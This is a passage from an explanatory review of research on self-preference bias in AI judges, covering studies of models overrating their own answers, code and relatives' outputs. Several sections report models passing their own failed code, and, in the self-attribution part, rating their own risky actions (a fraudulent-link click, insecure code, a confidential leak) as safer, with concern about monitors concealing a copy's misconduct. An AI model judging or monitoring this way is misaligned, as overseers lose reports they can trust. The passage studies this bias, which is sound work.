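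The most convincing results in the study are for models in the middle of the table, where errors are less of a problem because they can go either way. The outside judges place GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 between 4.5 and 4.7, and these models show biases of +2.94, +0.68 and +0.65 respectively.

Each judge's bias also slightly inflates the bias measured for the others. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by a total of one place. If all eight judges moved their own answers up by *b* places, the other judges would rank each answer *b*/7 places lower on average, and the measured bias would be *b* + *b*/7. On that assumption, an average measured bias of 1.22 places corresponds to a real bias of about 1.07 places.

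More importantly, the outside judges may not be a good standard. The team had planned a blinded review by physicians but had not completed it, so the rankings show only how the models compare with one another. Sol's high rankings of its own answers could be correct if it detects clinical merits that seven other models miss. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary on a second run.

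Models may be a poor substitute for people here. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve language-model judges. The five best judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the people (0.46 against 0.28, after correcting for chance). A judge that disagrees with a panel of models may therefore be avoiding a mistake that the panel shares.

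Mikhailov and colleagues still found self-preference when they used the human verdicts as part of the standard. They examined twelve combinations of a judge with answers from itself or a related model, and nine showed a bias of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. The average effect was largest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded, and smallest for safety, where the annotators nearly always called a tie. These were mostly older models. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the study could not measure how often a second would have disagreed.

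### Failures that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues did not need a panel because they chose tasks where a program can determine which judgments are correct. They tested twelve models, from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to open models with 4 billion parameters. Each model produced answers, then judged every model's answers against a rubric, one criterion at a time.

They looked only at criteria that an answer fails and asked how often the judge passes them anyway. Their main measure is a ratio:

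**Ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes**

The lower figure averages over models from outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards its own work and theirs, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as likely to overlook a failure of its own as one of theirs.

In IFEval, a set of 541 requests with simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but this is based on just 7 mistakes because GPT-5 failed only 32 of the instructions.

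The differences were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Each hidden test served as one criterion, and the judge had to predict whether the program would pass it. Results for eight of the judges appear below.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
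| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, despite its ratio of 20. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it also missed many failures by other models. GPT-5's ratio is so high mainly because it hardly ever passes other models' failures. The gap in percentage points is a safer way to compare judges, and GPT-5 is still the worst by that measure.

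GPT-5's 97% accuracy as a judge hides this gap because it gave almost 70,000 verdicts, and only about half a per cent of them were on its own 337 failures. Counting the 128 false passes would also have a modest effect on its score, raising the share of tests it passed from about 94% to about 96%.

Strong programmers tend to leave subtler bugs, which could explain part of the gap. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests involved programs on which the twelve judges did badly as a group, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker model. Pombal's team therefore compared GPT-5 with similarly capable models, one at a time, on tests that both had failed. On these, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. The confidence intervals are wide (the first runs from 3.1 to 12.8), but both are well above 1, which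 would mean no favouritism.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate favouritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way twice.

### Ten points on HealthBench, or four

HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of which are matters of judgement, such as tone, that no program can check. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models from different families as the reference, and calculated how much each judge's score for a model differed from it. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models, so that a generally lenient judge wouldn't look biased.

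The paper's abstract states that self-preference skews scores "by up to 10 points" out of 100. That figure comes from Gemma 3 4B, which gave itself 10.9 points too many. It is one of the smallest models in the study and agreed with the reference on only 71% of criteria, so few developers would choose it to run a benchmark. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many. This matters more because people use models of that class as judges. The other ten models gave themselves between 2.1 points too few and 2.6 too many.

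The reference vote may have undervalued GPT-5 somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge from another developer, also rated GPT-5 higher than the vote did, by 1.9 points after the same adjustment for leniency. But one of the five voters was another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, and its vote could hide some of the bias. When the team rebuilt the vote without OpenAI models, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

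Five of the twelve judges had a ratio below 1 on HealthBench, so they overlooked their own failures less often than other models'. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 0.71. A model can still give itself too high a score without favouring itself. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80 but overrated its own answers by 2.6 points. Its answers failed many criteria, which gave every lenient judge more chances to overlook a failure, and several judges overrated Scout by more than Scout did.

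### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues tried to control for answer quality. They gave 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, to twenty models. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer on a ten-point scale. The team treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human readers.

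Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by others. It saw every pair in both orders, and the team counted a vote for itself only if it picked its own answer both times. From this rate they subtracted a baseline, which is how often the same judge twice picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own:

**Bias = rate of picking its own answer twice − rate of picking a designated answer by another model twice**

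Of the twenty models, eight favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves, and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, +0.307. It picked its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar baseline, 42.2%, but picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, for a bias of −0.229.

A judge can have a near-zero bias score without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 because it almost never picked the same answer twice, whether or not the answer was its own. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven models, including Llama 3.2 3B, chose correctly less than 80% of the time, and the team treats their bias scores as practically meaningless. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, two capable models that reason at length, were among the seven and did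 hardly better than chance. The instruction to reply with only a single letter may have hurt them, so this isn't good evidence that they can't judge.

That leaves thirteen judges. Six had a positive bias of more than 0.08, four had a negative bias of more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Bad judging alone therefore does not explain negative self-preference. The results for LongCat and Claude also kept their signs under stricter and looser definitions of "equal".

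It is less certain that the paired answers really were equal. When the two scoring models marked the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the maximum gap between answers counted as equal. Three human experts reviewed close cases and agreed with the automatic method about which answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. If the scoring models overrated Claude's answers, Claude's preference for its rivals could be good judgement. Claude would then look biased against itself for the same reason that GPT-5.6 Sol might look biased in its own favour in the Stanford study.

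Contrary to the paper's claim, the baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general taste, such as a liking for long answers. Under the published definition, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, with each answer designated once. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice, whatever its taste, so it corrects for indecision. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score, even if it would have liked the same answers from any other model.

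### One model, opposite results

Four models appear in both of the last two studies, though the Qwen version may differ. An even-handed judge scores 0 on equal-quality pairs and 1 on each of the three ratios.

| Model | Equal-quality pairs | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical chat (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.229 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.152 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
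| Gemma 3 12B | +0.181 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.090 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems strongly biased against itself when it chooses between two equally good answers, and biased towards itself when it checks code. These findings are compatible because the first task tests which answer a judge likes better, while checking code that fails a criterion tests whether the judge notices the mistake. A model could easily prefer another model's prose and still miss bugs in its own code.

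Llama 3.3 70B's results also varied by test. It disfavoured its own answers by 15.1 points on equal-quality pairs, and by 3.2 points in the PRIMEAPE comparison with human verdicts. But in the reruns by Roytburg and colleagues, it picked its own wrong answers to factual questions 23 points more often than another model's wrong answers. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they make it doubtful that a model has a fixed level of self-preference that a single test could measure.

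The Stanford study falls between these two kinds of test. Its judges ranked good and bad answers together, so their rankings reflect both their preferences and the flaws they miss. It also used a later generation of models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which favoured itself by 0.65 places. Nobody has tested Sonnet 5 on the other team's equal-quality pairs, so it is unclear whether the change from Sonnet 4.5 comes from the model or the method.

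### Are more capable judges fairer?

None of the three studies found that more capable models are less biased towards their own work. Of the twenty models, LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at recognising a clearly better answer (87 times out of 100), but it also had the largest bias towards itself on equal-quality pairs. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 each recognised the better answer 82 times out of 100, but the older model's bias was +0.024 and the newer one's was +0.226. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

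In the medical rankings, the more capable model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen had a larger bias than the company's cheaper model, while Google's cheaper model had the larger bias. The size of the bias did not track the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and had the fourth-largest bias, and the two Qwen models wrote the worst answers and had fairly small biases. But a model whose answers already rank near the top can't place them much higher. The outside judges gave Opus an average rank of 2.0, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place.

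Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias either. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Both reasoning models gave their own answers higher win rates than the gold judges did, and their bias was not consistently smaller than the ordinary model's. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues set the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to low, medium and high. GPT-5's ratio went from 1.71 to 1.48 to 1.60, and Claude's from 1.56 to 1.55 to 1.63, but the intervals were too wide for these differences to show a change.

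A fairer judge can still be the worse choice, however. Llama 4 Scout was far more even-handed than GPT-5 on code, with a ratio close to 1, but it caught only 32% of unrelated models' failures and 21% of its own. GPT-5 caught 98% and 62%, respectively. Scout was even-handed mainly because it missed most of the bugs in everyone's code, so a developer who replaced GPT-5 with it for fairness would catch far fewer of them.

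## Why do models favour their own work?

When GPT-5 had to predict which tests a program would fail, it missed 38% of the failed tests if it had written the program itself and 2% if an unrelated model had, although the request never named the author. Researchers have offered several explanations for results like this. A model might favour its own writing because it recognises it. It might prefer familiar text whoever wrote it, or agree with an answer because it would have reached the same conclusion. It might also respond to its own name, or stand by something it has already done. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

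### Recognising one's own summaries

The best-known case for self-recognition comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles, each with a human-written summary, from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 then summarised the same articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate requests which summary was better and which one it had written.

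Without any special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The study had no human ratings to compare this with, but some of the preference must have been undeserved. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's on 70% of articles, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own on 50%. Then each model prefers its own summary on at least 20% of the same articles, and they can't both be right. In the study, the two scores for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

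To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the team changed how well the models recognised their own writing. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the finished models further on examples of one task. The examples came from 500 articles and included the right answer to "which one did you write?". On the other 500 articles, both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across versions of the two models, the relationship between recognition and preference was roughly linear, and versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more.

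The fine-tuned models had not become better writers. When judges compared their new summaries with the old ones, the average preference for the new was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would indicate a tie. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, also followed the same linear trend.

Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that the link was not a side effect of fine-tuning, but a more mundane explanation also fits. In both questions, the model sees an article and two summaries and has to choose one. A model trained heavily on one question may give the same answer to the other, so the two scores would move together without either causing the other. Training a model to pick the longer summary could have the same effect.

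The results for individual articles are also mixed. The team measured the correlation between each model's confidence that a summary was its own and its confidence that the summary was better, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. After training on 500 XSum articles, GPT-3.5's correlation on XSum rose from 0.41 to 0.74, but Llama 2's fell from 0.73 to 0.58. The paper describes its evidence for a causal link as initial and limits the claim to a model's general ability to recognise itself.

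### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own work without recognising it, if it likes familiar text and its own text is the most familiar. Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word). Perplexity turns the probabilities of the words in a text into one number:

**Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the words)**

If a model gave every word in a text a one-in-four probability, the text's perplexity would be 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated words to which it gave a high probability.

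Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea on 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two chatbots' answers. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's choices with the human votes. Four of the six models tested this way favoured the more familiar (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For those four, whether the judge had written one of the answers seemed to make little difference once familiarity was taken into account.

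However, this test left out GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference bias in the study, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity scores. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, strongly favoured familiar text but underrated its own answers overall, so a preference for familiar text doesn't always lead to self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues ran a stricter test on the rubric data described earlier. They sorted the answers each judge had marked into four equal groups by perplexity. Within each group, they recalculated how many times likelier the judge was to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models. If familiarity fully explained the bias, this ratio should be close to 1 among equally familiar answers. They repeated the calculation with answers grouped by length, and again with answers grouped by whether the judge identified them as its own.

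| Answers compared | Instructions (IFEval) | Medical chat (HealthBench) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers the judge identified as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own answers the judge did not identify | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

The first three rows cover nine open models, and the two on length cover all twelve judges, including GPT-5.

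Even among the quarter of answers most familiar to them, the judges were still 48% more likely to overlook failures in their own code (confidence interval 10% to 161%). The difference was only 3% on medical chat, and there was none on instructions. Familiarity may explain the bias on instructions, but probably not all of it on code. Even the code result is uncertain, because a judge's own programs could be more familiar to it than the others in the same quarter. The other three quarters provide little evidence because they contain few of the judges' own answers.

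In tests on code, judges were 88% more likely to overlook failures in programs they identified as their own, and less likely than normal to overlook failures in programs they had written but did not identify as their own. These results seem to strongly support Panickssery's explanation, but they could also arise without any recognition. A judge that has to guess whether it wrote a program may say yes because the program looks right to it, and then overlook its failures for the same reason.

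On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest programs and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are presumably harder to check, but it is less clear why a judge should have particular trouble with its own.

### Wording and agreement

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) edited answers rather than sorting them after the fact. Their models read passages of about 4,200 words, picked one of four answers to a question and gave a reason. The study concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Across more than 6,600 such cases, the correlation between judges recognising their own answers and preferring them was 0.63.

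Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the change, with five people looking at each, and found no difference in quality. The judge models still chose their own wrong answers less often after the change. Results for four of these models appear below.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer: before → after | Picked its own wrong answer: before → after |
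|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |

The same edits had much less effect on the study's five main judges when they compared two other models' answers. The wording of a judge's own answer therefore has some effect on its verdict beyond quality. But this experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because AI-writing detectors rely on a related effect, in which changing a few words raises a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it. The synonyms may have worked by making the answer less familiar.

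Mistral Small's preference for its own answers is difficult to explain by self-recognition. It identified its own answers correctly only 8% of the time, yet chose its own wrong answer in 73% of cases, more often than any of the other three models. Its recognition score may be low partly because its replies were inconsistent, but it evidently favoured its own answers without reliably identifying them.

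Mahbub and Feng found a similar result when they had another model rewrite computer programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own incorrect programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the correct program 23% of the time before the rewriting and 55% after. Its recognition of its own programs hardly changed, going from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages are probably based on few programs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

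In the most informative experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If the judge relied only on style, it should no longer have recognised or favoured its own answer. Contrary to their expectations, both recognition and self-preference increased. Mahbub and Feng concluded that, once the styles matched, the judges favoured the answer they agreed with. That would also explain why the judges claimed to have written that answer.

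To compare the influence of style and agreement, the researchers had the judge write an explanation for its rival's correct answer, and had the rival write one for the judge's wrong answer. The three larger models then chose the correct answer more often, even though they had originally rejected it, while the two smaller ones chose it less often. Style seems to matter more in larger models, although larger models may also write more convincing explanations.

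Replacing two words with synonyms changed some verdicts without changing what the answers concluded, so agreement can't be the whole explanation either. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that a judge's bias was influenced by the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of its training. If a judge favours answers it agrees with, it will also favour any other model that makes the same mistakes.

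### The model's name

None of these judges saw who had written what, so another test is to show them the wrong name. Malacaria and Zhang (2026) did this in *Structured but Fragile*, using plans for defending computer networks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose security measures for seven kinds of attack, such as ransomware, under several budgets. The same four models then rated the plans on a six-step scale from "very bad" to "excellent", first without names and then with the wrong ones. ChatGPT's plan was labelled as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, Gemini's as Grok's, and Grok's as ChatGPT's.

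If Claude had rated ChatGPT's plan "good" when it was anonymous and "excellent" when it was labelled as Claude's, the shift would be two steps. The average shift over 27 comparisons per judge was +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for Grok and −0.26 for Gemini. The average across all 108 comparisons was zero, and so was each judge's median.

When the researchers labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. A judge's own name had no comparable effect. Gemini and Grok had rated their own plans slightly higher when all the names were hidden, but neither gave higher scores to plans labelled with its name, so the higher scores in the anonymous round probably came from something in the plans themselves.

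The results vary somewhat around the zero average, and the study gives no confidence intervals for it. The test also revealed names on the rival plans, which could have separately affected a judge's ratings. Panickssery's team had earlier found a stronger effect in a small experiment with news summaries. On the XSum collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the names were swapped. But the swap made no clear difference for them on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection. Seeing its own name can therefore affect a model's verdict in some settings, but this can't explain the bias in experiments that hide the names.

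### Rating an action one has just taken

Models that send emails, click links or change code may also have to judge whether those actions were safe. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) tested ten models on 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. In one example, the researchers forced the models to click a link in a fraudulent email. The models then rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged the same action in isolation.

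*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the research, distinguishes two ways of telling a model that an action is its own. The request can state it outright, with words such as "you wrote this", or the layout of the conversation can imply it. A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's messages and the model's, so anything in the model's messages looks like its own work. For comparison, the researchers put the same action into a user's message at the start of a new conversation.

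Telling a model who wrote a piece of insecure code made little difference to how risky it rated the code. On a ten-point scale, its average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the researchers named the model itself, another model, or no author. The ratings fell much further when the code appeared in the model's own earlier message. In one test, this implied authorship made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written by following malicious instructions hidden in the files. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

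Because the judge and the action stay the same, neither the quality of the action nor the judge's general taste in style can explain the change in rating. Khullar and colleagues tested another explanation, that any model would become more lenient when it answers a follow-up question. They used software repairs, which automatic tests could show to be right or wrong, and measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs, this chance was 99% in a new conversation, 92% in a follow-up question, and 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing repairs. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs as if they were its own, the figure stayed at 99%.

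The layout of the conversation therefore has its strongest effect when the model actually wrote the text. Something in the text must also contribute, perhaps familiar wording or a line of argument the model tends to repeat, but the experiments don't show which. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated its code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The effect is also less general than the 2025 version suggested in calling the bias "robust across domains". It appeared in the computer tasks, where other people or programs had supplied the actions. But when ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, only three were more lenient on average if an essay was presented as their own. The other seven were harsher, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. The tests used short, artificial conversations, so the size of the effect during hours of real work is unknown.

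### Is any of this self-interest?

The evidence is strongest for two causes. Judges tend to agree with conclusions they have already reached, as the paraphrasing experiment suggests, and they are often more lenient towards their own work when it appears as their own turn in the conversation. Familiar wording probably contributes too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a model recognising its own work. Recognition may also be a cause, since it is correlated with self-preference in several studies, but no experiment has yet changed a model's ability to recognise its work without changing anything else.

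Self-interest describes none of these causes well. A judge with an interest in the result favours a party because the judge gains if that party wins. Such a judge should become more generous on learning that a piece of work is its own, but the judges in the cybersecurity and self-attribution studies hardly did. They were more generous when the conversation implied authorship without stating it. Panickssery and colleagues write in their title that models "recognize and favor" their own work, but they use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text, and do not claim that a model has any idea of itself.

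A model that favours its own work is better compared to a writer who misses errors in their own draft because they know what they meant to say. Khullar and colleagues similarly compare it to people who keep putting money into a failing project because they started it. People can make both mistakes without gaining anything from them.

Some researchers worry that a more capable model, asked to monitor a copy of itself, might deliberately conceal the copy's misconduct. Khullar's team thinks its results have a different cause, because the models it tested are very unlikely to be plotting anything. A developer who finds that a monitor is lenient towards its own actions therefore can't conclude that it is protecting itself. But the harmful action gets through in either case, so the developer can't rely on the monitor to report such actions even after ruling out that motive.

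## Does the bias reach a model's relatives and its maker?

If a model favours its own work because the wording is familiar or because it agrees with the conclusion, it may favour other models' work for the same reasons. A smaller model from the same developer may write in much the same way, and so may a model that another company trained on the first one's answers. A developer who wants an outside judge therefore has to decide how closely related the judge can be to the model it evaluates.

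### Models from the same family

Pombal and colleagues repeated their comparison of overlooked failures, this time for other models in the judge's family. A ratio of 1 again means no favour.

| Judge | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical chat (HealthBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.95 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
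| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

On code, eleven of the twelve judges were more lenient toward related models than unrelated ones, by more than chance would explain. Outside OpenAI, though, no ratio was higher than 1.70. GPT-5 had only one relative in the study, GPT-oss-120B. The ratios imply that GPT-5 passed about 22% of that model's failures, compared with 2% of unrelated models' failures and 38% of its own.

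GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of GPT-5's faulty code but only 20% of its own. The likelier reason is that GPT-5 is the better programmer and leaves subtler bugs, since the gap would be odd if the cause were a bias toward its own work. Some of the apparent bias toward related models on code is probably due to their mistakes being harder to spot.

Pombal and colleagues point out that in the medical scores, Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 100. But both Llama judges also overrated it by more than 3 points, and two of the three Qwen judges by more than 4, so kinship is not needed to explain this. The smallest Gemma's verdicts are better evidence of bias toward relatives. It overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no other judge overrated either by as much as one point.

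After adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored its relative 1.5 points below the reference on the same test, even though its ratio was 1.37. The ratio counts only failures that a judge lets through, so a judge can let through more of a relative's failures and still mark the relative down elsewhere.

In the medical rankings from Stanford, Ansari and colleagues compared how a model family's two answers were ranked by judges from that family and by judges from other families. Judges from the same family ranked the answers 1.27 places higher (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31), about the same as the 1.22 places for a model's own answer. The team warns that the family figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the analysis can't separate favour for relatives from favour for oneself.

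Each family has two judges and two answers, which makes four verdicts, only two of which concern the judge's own answer. If judges favoured only their own answers, adding the other two verdicts should have cut the average roughly in half, to about 0.6 places, but it did not fall. If the four verdicts count equally, the two published figures together imply that judges favour their own answers by about 1.4 places and their relatives' answers by about 1.2, both measured against judges from other families. These are averages over four families and don't show the cause, but they suggest that a sibling model is hardly more independent than the model that wrote the answer.

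Some older models show the same bias when human scores are the standard of quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models.

### Kinship across company lines

Companies also build on each other's published models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied bias among twelve models that can read images as well as text. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored every caption twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, which produced 1.3 million scores.

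The team adjusted the average scores first for each judge's leniency, so that a lenient judge did not look partial, and then for the quality of each model's captions, so that a model that wrote good captions did not look favoured. A positive adjusted score means that a judge scored a model's captions higher than the judge's general leniency and the captions' general quality would predict.

All twelve models had positive scores for their own captions. Four of them were built on Qwen language models, including Molmo, which comes from a different developer. When these four judged one another's captions, nine of the twelve pairings of judge and captioner had positive scores. By the team's count, that was the second-highest total for any four of the twelve models. The evidence is still modest, since twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

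LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. This result is easier to explain, because LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image reader to its language model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, although they come from rival companies in different countries. Koyama and colleagues could not say whether the cause was shared training text or similar design, because the companies do not publish enough about either.

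### Students of the judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge favours models trained on text written by the judge or one of its relatives. This hidden connection is easy to create in a laboratory. The name is modelled on "data leakage", in which test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its results.

In their main experiment, the team trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 requests and another copy on Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the same requests. Both copies then answered the same test questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini each judged which copy had done better. Neither judge had written any of the answers it compared, so a rule that only stops models from judging their own answers would have allowed both to judge.

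The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge:

**Score for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) ÷ that average**

The published figure is the average of the two students' scores. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, so its score is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o judges, so its score and the published figure are also 20%.

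For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with larger Qwen students. If the students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each teacher picked its own student as the winner in about 62% of the contests. The scores were 16.4% and 21.9% for Llama 3.3 and Gemini, but −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Those last two figures do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge each other's students fairly. The score measures how far two teachers disagree, with no outside standard of quality. If GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar responses, each will rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and the score will be close to zero even if both are biased against other models' students.

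Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral student models and the GPT and Gemini families throughout.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge, and reused the same requests | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge, and used new requests | 22.3% |
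| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows involve two rounds of training. A Mistral model learned from GPT-4o, then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o judged. The bias remained almost as strong, even though GPT-4o had written none of the new model's training data.

The bias was much weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. In the fourth row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in the last row the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These last two were older and less capable models, and a judge that makes more random mistakes pulls both students' win rates towards 50%, which lowers the score. Worse judging, as well as more distant kinship, may therefore have contributed to the drop from 8.9% to 2.8%.

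The amount and type of training also mattered. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with text from other sources, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. Training on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of on its writing, reduced the score from 23.6% to 5.2%. Teachers did not favour students that had only seen four of the teacher's answers as examples, without any training.

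### What the student inherits

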